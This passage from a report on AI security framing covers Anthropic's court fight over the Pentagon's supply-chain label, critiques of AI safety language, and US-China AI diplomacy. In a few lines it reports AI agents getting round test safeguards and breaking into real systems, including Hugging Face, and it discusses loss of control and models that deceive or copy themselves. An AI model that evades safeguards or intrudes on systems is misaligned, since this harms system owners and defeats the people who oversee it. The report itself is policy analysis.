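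On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The administration asked the court on 18 November to deny the request, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

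For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts and order contractors to remove it from work they do for the military. It cannot enforce the wider ban, so other agencies may use Claude and contractors may use it in their other business.

### Elected authority against a supplier's judgement

The government's best argument is about democracy. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and courts enforce them, but nobody elected Amodei. MeriTalk quotes Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, as saying after the April ruling that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department, "not a tech company". If every supplier could add its own conditions, the armed forces would have to follow differing private rules written by people who answer to shareholders.

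There is also the practical argument that an officer under fire cannot stop to ask a company's lawyers whether a task counts as autonomous warfare. Switching suppliers does not fully solve this, because other companies may have built Claude into the products they sell to the military. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, partly reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that the department's supply chain consists of weapons developers, so a tool they may not use for weapons is a risk to it. He said Anthropic's terms barred "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. That is a longer list than the two uses in the court record, and if he is right, his practical complaint is stronger than the one Lin considered.

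The department also denied wanting the two forbidden uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes department spokesman Sean Parnell as saying it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this account, Anthropic's clauses were unnecessary and insulting to the people who had to sign them.

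Anthropic could reply that the department would then lose nothing by agreeing to the limits. Its objection on autonomous weapons was mainly that the models available at the time were not competent enough. A model can do a lawful task badly, and the company that trained it has seen it fail in ways that a customer has not. Better models might eventually remove this objection.

Amodei's objection to surveillance was more political. Officials can lawfully buy or collect many scattered facts about people, and AI could combine them into detailed records of almost everyone. Congress should decide whether the law allows this, and Anthropic has no special expertise on that question. But a company doesn't need such expertise to decline work it thinks is wrong, as long as the customer can go elsewhere.

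Anthropic's strongest point is that the Pentagon could use another supplier, as Hegseth himself said. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges in May that the government could decline to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin agreed that the department was free to choose its suppliers. Elected authority gives the government good reason to reject a contract it dislikes, and perhaps to keep Claude out of weapons that other companies build, but it does not explain why a defence contractor should have to stop using Claude to answer customers' emails.

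"All lawful uses" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the government would itself decide much of what the clause allows. A 2023 Pentagon directive, for example, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department wrote that rule and can change it.

### Protection or exposure

Anthropic had done more than most developers to present itself as a partner in national security. It had built a model for the security agencies, and in 2025 it had asked the White House to speed up the government's use of AI. If adopting the security framing protects a developer, Anthropic should have been well protected.

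Anthropic did gain some protection. In court, it could cite its clearance and the positive feedback it had received from government customers. Lin noted that the department had cleared Anthropic while the same restrictions were in place, and had not treated those restrictions as a security risk. The military also still wanted the product. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that American forces used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. Michael had described Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced cyber capabilities, as "a separate national security moment", and by August officials were discussing how to work with the company on it.

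But working closely with the military also made Anthropic easier to threaten than a developer that had never sold to it. Anthropic's services had become so useful that Hegseth could threaten to compel the company to provide them, and because it was already a supplier, he could call it a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic's opponents also used its warnings about AI against it. Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, citing the company's own statements about the threats the most advanced models pose to the world. When a company says its technology could be dangerous and is hard to control, officials can use that as an argument for controlling the company. The D.C. Circuit majority similarly treated a developer's influence over its model as a possible security threat, although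 developers describe training models to refuse harmful requests as safety work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says that the judges relied on Anthropic's training of the model, and on its theoretical ability to send updates, to find that the software was "subject to manipulation".

The commercial damage is uncertain. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed the figure. Its shares still began trading on 19 November in the largest share offering ever, which raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company with less private business might not have been able to refuse.

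On the whole, the security framing gave Anthropic access but little say over how the military used what it supplied. Officials valued its help as long as it did not limit their choices. Anthropic's protection in California came from the First Amendment and the rules for fair procedure, which any critic of the government could have invoked.

### The claim that safety language lowers military standards

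Some critics would deny that Anthropic was ever a good guardian of military safety. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". They argue that the AI field borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering, discarded its meaning, and used talk of an arms race and existential risk to justify putting unproven systems into military service. Both work at the AI Now Institute, where Heidy Khlaaf had also criticised the renaming of the British institute.

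Khlaaf and West begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr argued that experts should estimate how likely a machine is to kill people, while society should decide, through its democratic institutions, how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed. Khlaaf and West argue that no public body has set such a threshold for AI, so the companies have set their own.

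Engineers can state their thresholds in numbers. Khlaaf and West give the example of safety integrity levels, which grade how often a protective function, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail when needed. At the lowest level, it may fail in 100 to 1,000 of every 10,000 emergencies (1% to 10%), and at the highest level, in at most one (0.001% to 0.01%).

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets its threshold for a particular job in a particular setting. Khlaaf and West complain that AI developers use the term differently. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, derives a target from the safety case, although the target should come first. Developers also promise that a model will not "undermine" their safety measures or cause a "catastrophe" without saying what these words mean or what failure rate they would accept. Their examples include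 Anthropic's scaling policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models.

Much of this is consistent with established engineering practice. Under the Pentagon's own safety standard, MIL-STD-882, engineers are to eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the rest to a defined level. Aviation regulators approve a particular design for particular conditions, not vehicles in general. Similarly, a high score on a general test is very weak evidence that a model can pick out a legitimate target in bad weather while working in a language it handles poorly. An official who sees the words "safety case" in a company's document may believe the company has met a standard it never tried to meet.

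Khlaaf and West are less convincing about alignment, which they largely treat as speculation about a system's intent. Yet they define safety as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way, even when the hazard comes from the system's intent. A year after the paper, OpenAI's agents did this kind of harm when they broke into Hugging Face. Traditional hazard analysis works best when engineers can list what a machine does and how each part may fail, which nobody can do for a general model. Capability tests cannot replace proof that a model is fit for a task, but they may reveal hazards that traditional methods would miss.

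Their causal claim also needs more evidence. They do not show that an officer approved a weapon because a laboratory had written a weak safety case. Their best example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to decide how to evaluate AI models for defence. It tested general capabilities instead of following traditional safety practice, and ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". That shows a lower standard, but not that AI safety organisations caused it.

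In the 2026 dispute, the pressure to lower standards came from the government. Anthropic said its system was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and the official who had mocked "Utopian Idealism" told it to drop the restriction. Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development* quotes Hegseth's slogan "Speed wins; speed dominates" and reports that he gave the Pentagon's AI office 30 days to define "deployment velocity metrics" for its main projects. An office that must report its speed every month has a reason to treat a long test as a failure.

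On 13 November 2026, following Trump's order on official terminology, the Pentagon renamed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Its programmes did not change. In the department's announcement, summarised in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the office's head, Cameron Stanley, said that it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that experts quoted in the military press called the new term more aspirational than accurate. The name suggests an ability that nobody has demonstrated, a problem that Khlaaf and West would recognise. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts also urged the office to tell the public more,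 as it had done under its old name.

Khlaaf and West could answer that AI companies helped create the hurry. They cite a January 2025 article in which Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued for keeping America's AI advantage over China. Anthropic had also supplied a general-purpose model for national-security work and accepted its use in offensive cyber operations, though never for the two uses in dispute. The criticism is fair, but it applies more to rhetoric that fits the idea of an AI race than to safety language. A developer can warn that its models are unreliable without adding that the country must adopt them quickly.

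The dispute supports Khlaaf and West most strongly on who sets the threshold. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough, based on Anthropic's own training and tests. In the emails and statements that the court describes, neither side said how often an autonomous weapon would be allowed to attack the wrong person, or proposed that someone independent measure the error rate. Hegseth's clause did not set a threshold either, because a use can be legal without being safe. The department could still have tested Claude itself before relying on it.

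Blanche and the AI Now researchers Khlaaf and West agree that a technology company should not make such decisions. Blanche would leave them to the president and the Pentagon, while Khlaaf and West want legislators, courts and the public to settle how much risk is acceptable before anyone deploys the system. Congress could do part of this by requiring a model to meet a stated failure rate, in independent tests under realistic conditions, before the Pentagon uses it in any decision to kill. Anthropic would then have less reason to write its own limit into a contract, and the Pentagon could not dismiss Congress's limit as one company's opinion.

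## Diplomacy between shared danger and rivalry

Unlike Anthropic and the Pentagon, which could take their dispute to court, governments that disagree about AI have no authority above them. They therefore have to agree on what the danger is before they can act on it together. In November 2023 the United States and China both signed a declaration recognising that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In September 2026 neither signed a more demanding text, but four days after its launch the two countries agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

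### From Bletchley to Paris

The Bletchley Declaration came out on the first day of the British summit at which Rishi Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute. According to 10 Downing Street's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union endorsed it. They agreed that the most advanced models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", through misuse or "unintended issues of control". They described safe AI as benefiting the "global community" and named no hostile power.

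The signatories promised to support a network of researchers and to meet again. They accepted no limits on what anyone could build, which made the declaration easy to sign. The United States and China could both endorse its warning about a shared danger while they competed, even though the United States had already been restricting China's purchases of advanced chips for a year.

In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement in Paris on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but Britain and the United States refused. The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* mentions reports that American officials disliked such wording. Vice-President Vance told Europeans to approach AI "with optimism, rather than trepidation". Downing Street objected instead that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently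 address "harder questions around national security".

If both governments meant what they said, the United States thought the Paris process too fearful, and Britain thought the text too weak on security. Downing Street denied that its decision not to sign was related to the United States. The British institute was renamed three days later, which fits Downing Street's explanation but also fits a wish to please Washington.

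The network of government AI testers also changed its name. Nine countries and the EU formed it in November 2024, without China, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, after Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. An official can attend a meeting about measurement without accepting any claim about extinction, which probably helps keep reluctant governments involved. But outsiders can't easily tell from the new name why governments want the measurements.

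The table sets the two summit texts beside four events of late 2026.

| | Who or what is in danger | Who signed or took part | What is binding | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | The global community | 28 countries and the EU | Nothing | Signed | Signed |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Mainly people who miss out on AI's benefits, and the environment | About 60 countries | Nothing | Refused | Signed |
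| Call for control, 21 September 2026 | Safety and security in general | 20 countries and the European Commission | Nothing | Did not sign; Trump rejected global controls | Did not sign |
| Security Council briefing, 23 September 2026 | Everyone | The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke | Nothing | Trump had rejected global controls the day before | Xi called for human control that week |
| US-China dialogue, since September 2026 | The two countries | The United States and China | No published rules | Agreed, and calls it a dialogue on "SI" | Agreed, and calls it a dialogue on "AI" |
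| Manchester compact, planned for November 2027 | The public, if people lose control of AI | The G20, if its members agree | Nothing yet | Trump dismisses international guardrails | Favours human control in general |

### The call for control and the Security Council briefing

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched their joint statement as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), starts from recent cases in which AI systems got round test safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission. It makes three demands:

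1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

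It is odd to address the first demand to companies, since a test isn't really mandatory if the company that imposes it can drop it. Like the NSA's reviews, tests before deployment would come too late to prevent a breach like the one at Hugging Face. The third demand is more ambitious, and a government worried about loss of control would want it most. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the signatories set no thresholds and created no agency, leaving all the details to later negotiation.

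At launch, 22 leaders had signed the call for global AI safeguards, including two Finns and three foreign ministers. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries whose leaders had not signed. The signatories were therefore asking for rules that would mostly apply to other countries' companies. They can influence those companies by setting conditions for selling AI in their own markets, but they cannot inspect an American or Chinese laboratory without its government's help.

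In CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore gave a practical reason for signing, saying that AI risks cross borders and that governments had to "bring more countries along". An AI agent that escapes in California can attack a hospital in Singapore, so a small country can treat AI as a national-security risk and still conclude that it needs an international agreement.

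Trump told the General Assembly the next day that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He promised to encourage AI and have the Justice Department watch it. Andy Burnham spoke a few hours later and offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up one set of global principles.

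Burnham had not signed the Nordic statement. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister in Burnham's party, said he should have joined Britain's "natural allies". Jones thought the AI Security Institute's special access to American models partly explained why the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington. If he was right, the access Britain had won by working closely with American companies and officials made it less willing to join an agreement Trump disliked. At the UN, Burnham had announced an AI partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026).

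On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, the world's main institution for dealing with threats to peace. The Associated Press reported that they warned of a possible risk to all. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but the briefing itself was not binding. The United States and China can each veto a resolution, and Trump had indicated the day before that he would probably oppose one that limited AI.

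### Two accounts of one dialogue

Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. At trade talks on 20 September, the day before the Nordic launch, American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for communicating about AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the talks. The Chinese commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials from the two countries had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

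Trump and Xi Jinping endorsed the arrangement at a summit in Washington that ended on 25 September. Both governments said, in similar terms, that they would set up a channel for AI incidents, exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and meet again in November.

The United States and China disagreed on what to call their AI dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue". Asked about the difference, the ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could "seek consensus" on the phrase, which reads like a polite refusal. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* concludes that China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the new name.

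The two leaders also gave different reasons for talking. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes Trump as saying before the summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. On that account, the talks would change nothing. Xi did name a danger, saying that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control".

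Xi repeated the point when the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that he wanted closer coordination against AI's "safety risks". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the distinction that mattered so much to the British and American institutes is hard to make in Chinese. Chinese officials still complain about securitization. Six days before the meeting, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for more cooperation on AI and opposed turning too many subjects into security issues, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). China has an interest in making this argument because it wants to buy American chips.

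Bessent gave more detail than Trump. In a speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also said after the Shenzhen meeting that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports an agreement that would be the most important result so far, if it is real. But the article notes that neither government put it in writing, and the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military limits. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could give a single approval for a whole operation. In November 2024 Biden and Xi made a narrower but clearer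 agreement that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### What an incident channel could do

If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company during a test, defenders in China would see an attack coming from the United States. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an attack was not deliberate. A telephone line between them could help prevent a dangerous mistake, which was also the purpose of the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis.

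For the call to be useful, the laboratory would first have to notice the break-in and tell the American government, though no general federal law requires it to. An official would then have to decide that the event was serious enough to report. Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) says that earlier talks concerned incidents that reach the level of national security, but the two governments have not published a definition of such incidents. Stephen Wu, an investor who commented on the plan, asked whether it would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. If the United States suspected China of stealing the model, a call to Beijing would be an accusation rather than a warning about a shared problem.

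China would also have to believe what American officials said on the call. A government that had attacked on purpose could blame a runaway agent, and that excuse would become more useful as real accidents became more common. American officials could support their story by handing over the agents' logs, but those might reveal how the model finds weaknesses in networks. Chinese officials would face the same problem if the agents were theirs.

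*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the November round of China-US AI talks first settle which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. The two sides would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side failed to report. The commentary argued that governments cannot learn how the risk develops unless they keep a record of cases. It is not an official position, but it drew on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiating team, so it probably shows what some of them wanted.

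A shared record of AI accidents might do more good than emergency calls. A warning about loss of control can fail to slow a race if only one government believes it. If American and Chinese officials examined the same accidents, they would be more likely to reach similar estimates of the danger, even if they never trusted each other's motives. Sharing incident reports would not require either side to stop building anything, which makes it easier to agree on than a pause but also limits how much it can achieve.

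United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round was due on 27 November. It is unclear whether the officials met that day or agreed on a definition.

### Cooperating and competing in the same week

The United States kept working to keep China behind while the two countries negotiated over a common danger. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power abroad that they could not buy. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Bessent led the American side in the talks. His own department had helped to draft the latest curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option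 to contain chip row*.

In the interview in which he described the understanding on military decisions, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* concludes that the understanding does not signal an end to competition. Pursuing both the understanding and the lead is coherent if the only shared risk is a misunderstanding between governments, but it is harder to defend if the race makes laboratories careless, because trying to stay ahead then contributes to accidents.

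Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve the talks, but that an AI arms-control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Both judgments seem right, because a president who feels safely ahead sees little risk in talking but, as the history of nuclear treaties suggests, has little reason to accept limits.

The dialogue also depends on issues unrelated to AI. The AI talks take place under the trade mechanism, and the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027. China has broken off talks on shared dangers before. It suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024, over American arms sales to the island. In Shenzhen, Xi followed his remark about human control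 of AI with a warning about Taiwan.

However, AI talks held as part of the trade talks are more likely to survive a minor quarrel than a separate meeting of scientists, because the economic officials on both sides already meet regularly and neither government wants to lose the truce. A major quarrel would probably end both.

### Burnham's Manchester compact

Burnham hopes to get both countries to sign one text. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, to seek a "Manchester compact" on AI. He was responding to the AI Security Institute's letter about automated AI research. The leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

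10 Downing Street listed four guardrails on which he wants agreement:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors.

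The first guardrail deals with loss of control directly. But developers do not yet know how to guarantee that "AI does what we want," so a government could sign up to this guardrail without knowing what to require of anyone. The third is more useful to a negotiator, because a country either lets independent experts into its laboratories or it doesn't. It is probably also the one the United States and China would object to most, since an expert who can examine an unreleased model can learn how to copy or attack it.

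Burnham cited the cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions to support his warning, but the attack was evidence of misuse, not of a system escaping its operators. A G20 agreement could address both risks, though governments that readily cooperate against criminals may still refuse to let outsiders inspect their best models.

He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The offer responds to one of the demands in the Nordic statement, because many governments have nobody who can test an advanced model. Britain has an unusual amount to offer. Its institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (ABC News, 2026).

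The G20's one clear advantage over the Nordic initiative is that the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so either could weaken or refuse the compact, and its declarations have no legal force. At the UN in September, Burnham cited the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into effect. That is a fair precedent for turning voluntary principles into national law, as governments later did with stricter capital rules for banks. However, the crisis had already cost every large economy a great deal, and no government thought badly regulated banks would give it lasting power over its rivals.

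Timing is the other problem. The Straits Times reports that Burnham himself said the world could not wait until November 2027 to act. The institute was to publish details of proposed international standards before the December 2026 G20 meeting in Miami, so officials could start discussing them almost a year before the Manchester summit.

### Whether race talk or fear of accidents had more effect

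The strongest evidence that talk of a race blocks agreement comes from Washington. In 2023 the Biden administration signed a text about catastrophic harm. Two years later the Trump administration made winning the race a national-security priority, rejected the Paris statement, and then stayed out of the Nordic call. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation of a technology he called "almost completely good".

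But rivalry with China was already intense in 2023, so it cannot explain the whole change. When Trump called global controls "globalist", he was objecting to anyone outside the United States having authority over American companies, and he might have said the same if China had no AI industry. China did not sign the Nordic text either, although it often calls for international cooperation. France, Japan and India also did not sign, and each may have had its own reasons.

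Some evidence also supports fear of accidents as a motive for the talks. The leaders who signed in September cited that summer's break-ins, and the United States and China chose incidents as the subject of their channel. Two months later, a cyber-attack gave Burnham a reason for urgency. But the American and Chinese governments had discussed AI in 2024, before any of these events, and by September 2026 they wanted something to show for a summit that was mainly about trade. The accidents therefore explain what the two sides agreed to talk about better than they explain why they were talking.

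Whether a proposal could delay American companies seems to matter more than how frightened the leaders sounded. Trump accepted a telephone line, exchanges about testing, and a general promise about military decisions, none of which requires an American company to delay a model. He rejected any international body that might one day require a delay. Officials who think in terms of competition can treat loss of control as a common danger as long as cooperation doesn't risk such a delay. To accept that risk, they would have to believe that an accident could harm their country more than losing some of its lead.

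Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December, their fourth meeting of 2026. Sky News Arabia reports that, in the run-up to the summit, American agencies warned companies about the risks of new Chinese regulations, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of distorting the facts and applying double standards. If officials still produce a written definition of an AI incident and a deadline for reporting one, the two governments will have accepted their first specific obligation to each other on loss of control.

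## What text analyses and surveys show about the framings

Case studies of framing can mislead because a renaming or a public quarrel attracts more attention than a policy that stayed the same. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring the language of many documents or by randomly assigning people to read different messages. Both kinds of study exist for AI, though most of the researchers were asking slightly different questions from the ones considered here.

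### A network made of words

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, released in January 2026, Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang asked what governments do with AI once they have accepted it as a security threat. They compared official texts of 2023–2025 from the United States, the European Union and China. They name a few examples, such as the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but give no full list. They built a network for each jurisdiction in four steps:

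1. Software cleaned the texts and joined fixed expressions, so that "high risk" counted as one word.
2. A window 15 words wide moved through each text. Two words co-occurred whenever both were inside the window.
3. Each pair of words received a score for how much more often they co-occurred than chance would predict.
4. Guo and Zhang removed the pairs with low scores, but let a few central words such as "safety" keep any link that was frequent enough. The remaining pairs form the lines of the network.

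The score is called normalised pointwise mutual information. If P(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and P(x, y) the share that contain both words, the score is

log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y).

Suppose a text has 1,000 windows, with "safety" in 100 of them and "health" in 50. By chance, the words would appear together in about five windows. If they appear together in 20, the score is log₂ 4 divided by −log₂ 0.02, or about 0.35. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together.

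Guo and Zhang also measured each word's place in the network. Degree centrality is the share of the other words that a word is linked to, and they take it as a sign of what a government sees as the main problem. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with well-connected words. They take it as a sign of how the government exercises power, which is a more speculative inference.

| | European Union | United States | China |
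|---|---|---|---|
| Most links (out of 49 possible) | "High risk" (18) | "Risk" (19) | *Anquan*, meaning safety or security (14) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | "Conformity assessment" | "Education" | "Generative synthesis" (AI-made content) |
| Closest words to "safety", with scores | "Health" (0.52), "security" (0.32) | "Robustness" (0.38), "reliability" (0.34) | "Stability" (0.24), "evaluation" (0.23) |

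They conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system to make reliable, and China treats it as a service that must not disturb social order. On this view, an international agreement on "AI safety" could hide that its signatories mean different things by the term.

### How much the word links prove

The European result draws on 83 occurrences of "health", and about three-quarters of the windows that contain the word also contain "safety". But the AI Act repeats the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights", which may partly explain the link.

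The American result is much weaker, because "robustness" and "reliability" each seem to occur only once in the American texts, possibly in the same sentence. Each word appears in exactly 15 windows, and a single use of a word normally falls inside 15 successive windows. This is very little evidence for the claim that American officials see safety as an engineering property.

Guo and Zhang call *anquan* a "super-node" that connects technical subjects with political goals. But it has 14 links, the same number as "safety" has in the European and American networks. They calculated betweenness, which measures how often a word lies on the shortest path between two others. *Anquan* scores 0.05, far below "R&D" at 0.30 and "algorithm" at 0.29. The closeness of *anquan* to "stability", which occurs about nine times, is better evidence for their reading of China.

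The study provides little evidence on the rivalry between existential, security and competition framings. "China", "race" and "national security" are missing from the published list of leading American words. The most frequent entry is "automated system", with 209 uses, compared with 25 for "security", and "privacy" and "discrimination" also rank high. This suggests texts from the Biden years dominate the American collection. Guo and Zhang also pooled all three years, so their networks cannot show whether American language changed after President Trump took office.

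Word association cannot reveal motive either, because "safety must come before speed" and "speed must come before safety" produce the same links. It also cannot reveal effect, since a government may publish a rule and never enforce it, as Guo and Zhang acknowledge. But they go too far when they argue that the three jurisdictions' different definitions of AI mean they cannot be competing over a single asset, since two governments can disagree about what safety means and still want the same chips.

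Some evidence also suggests that Americans and Chinese mean the same thing when they discuss loss of control. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from both countries. A Chinese standards committee, for example, told AI providers to be careful with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. American lawmakers had heard similar warnings. Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and say their collection is not systematic, so it doesn't show how common such views are.

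### Counts of framings over time

The best count of framings in Congress covers 2017 to 2019, before governments changed how they talked about AI. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) used software to sort Twitter messages about AI from those years. Of 1,477 messages from members of Congress, 28% mentioned ethical or social effects, 28% mentioned innovation, and 13% mentioned competition with other countries. A message could count under more than one heading.

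Schiff then found that public attention predicted later attention in Congress for AI in general and for its economic side, but not for ethics. Public worry about harm therefore seems to have had little effect on what members of Congress discussed, though Schiff warns that his method gives only suggestive evidence about causes.

His competition category included both the economic and the national-security threat of losing to China, and he had no category for human extinction. He notes that a framing around "AI safety" has since become more popular. No comparable count of speeches, hearings or strategies seems to exist for 2023–2026, only small tallies such as one from the House hearing of June 2025, where four of 14 speakers raised loss of control. Congress publishes its transcripts, so researchers could code every hearing on AI since 2023 by who or what each speaker said was in danger.

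### A China-race message tested on the public

Even a perfect count would not show whether a framing changes anyone's mind. For that, researchers need to assign messages at random. The most relevant experiment on the public is old: GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in January 2019 by a research group then at the University of Oxford. It had 2,000 American respondents, who all read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The wording of the three other messages is in GovAI's *Appendix B*:

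- Nationalist: the government should invest much more to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a national-security official compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- War risk: to stay ahead, both countries may deploy military AI that they do not fully understand or control, with catastrophic accidents as a result. Elon Musk names the competition as the likeliest cause of a third world war.
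- Common humanity: the same warning about accidents, followed by the physicist Stephen Hawking, who says that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization but could also do good for the world.

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if the United States gave up some advantages.

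| Message | Agree with more military AI | Disagree with more military AI | Agree with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% |

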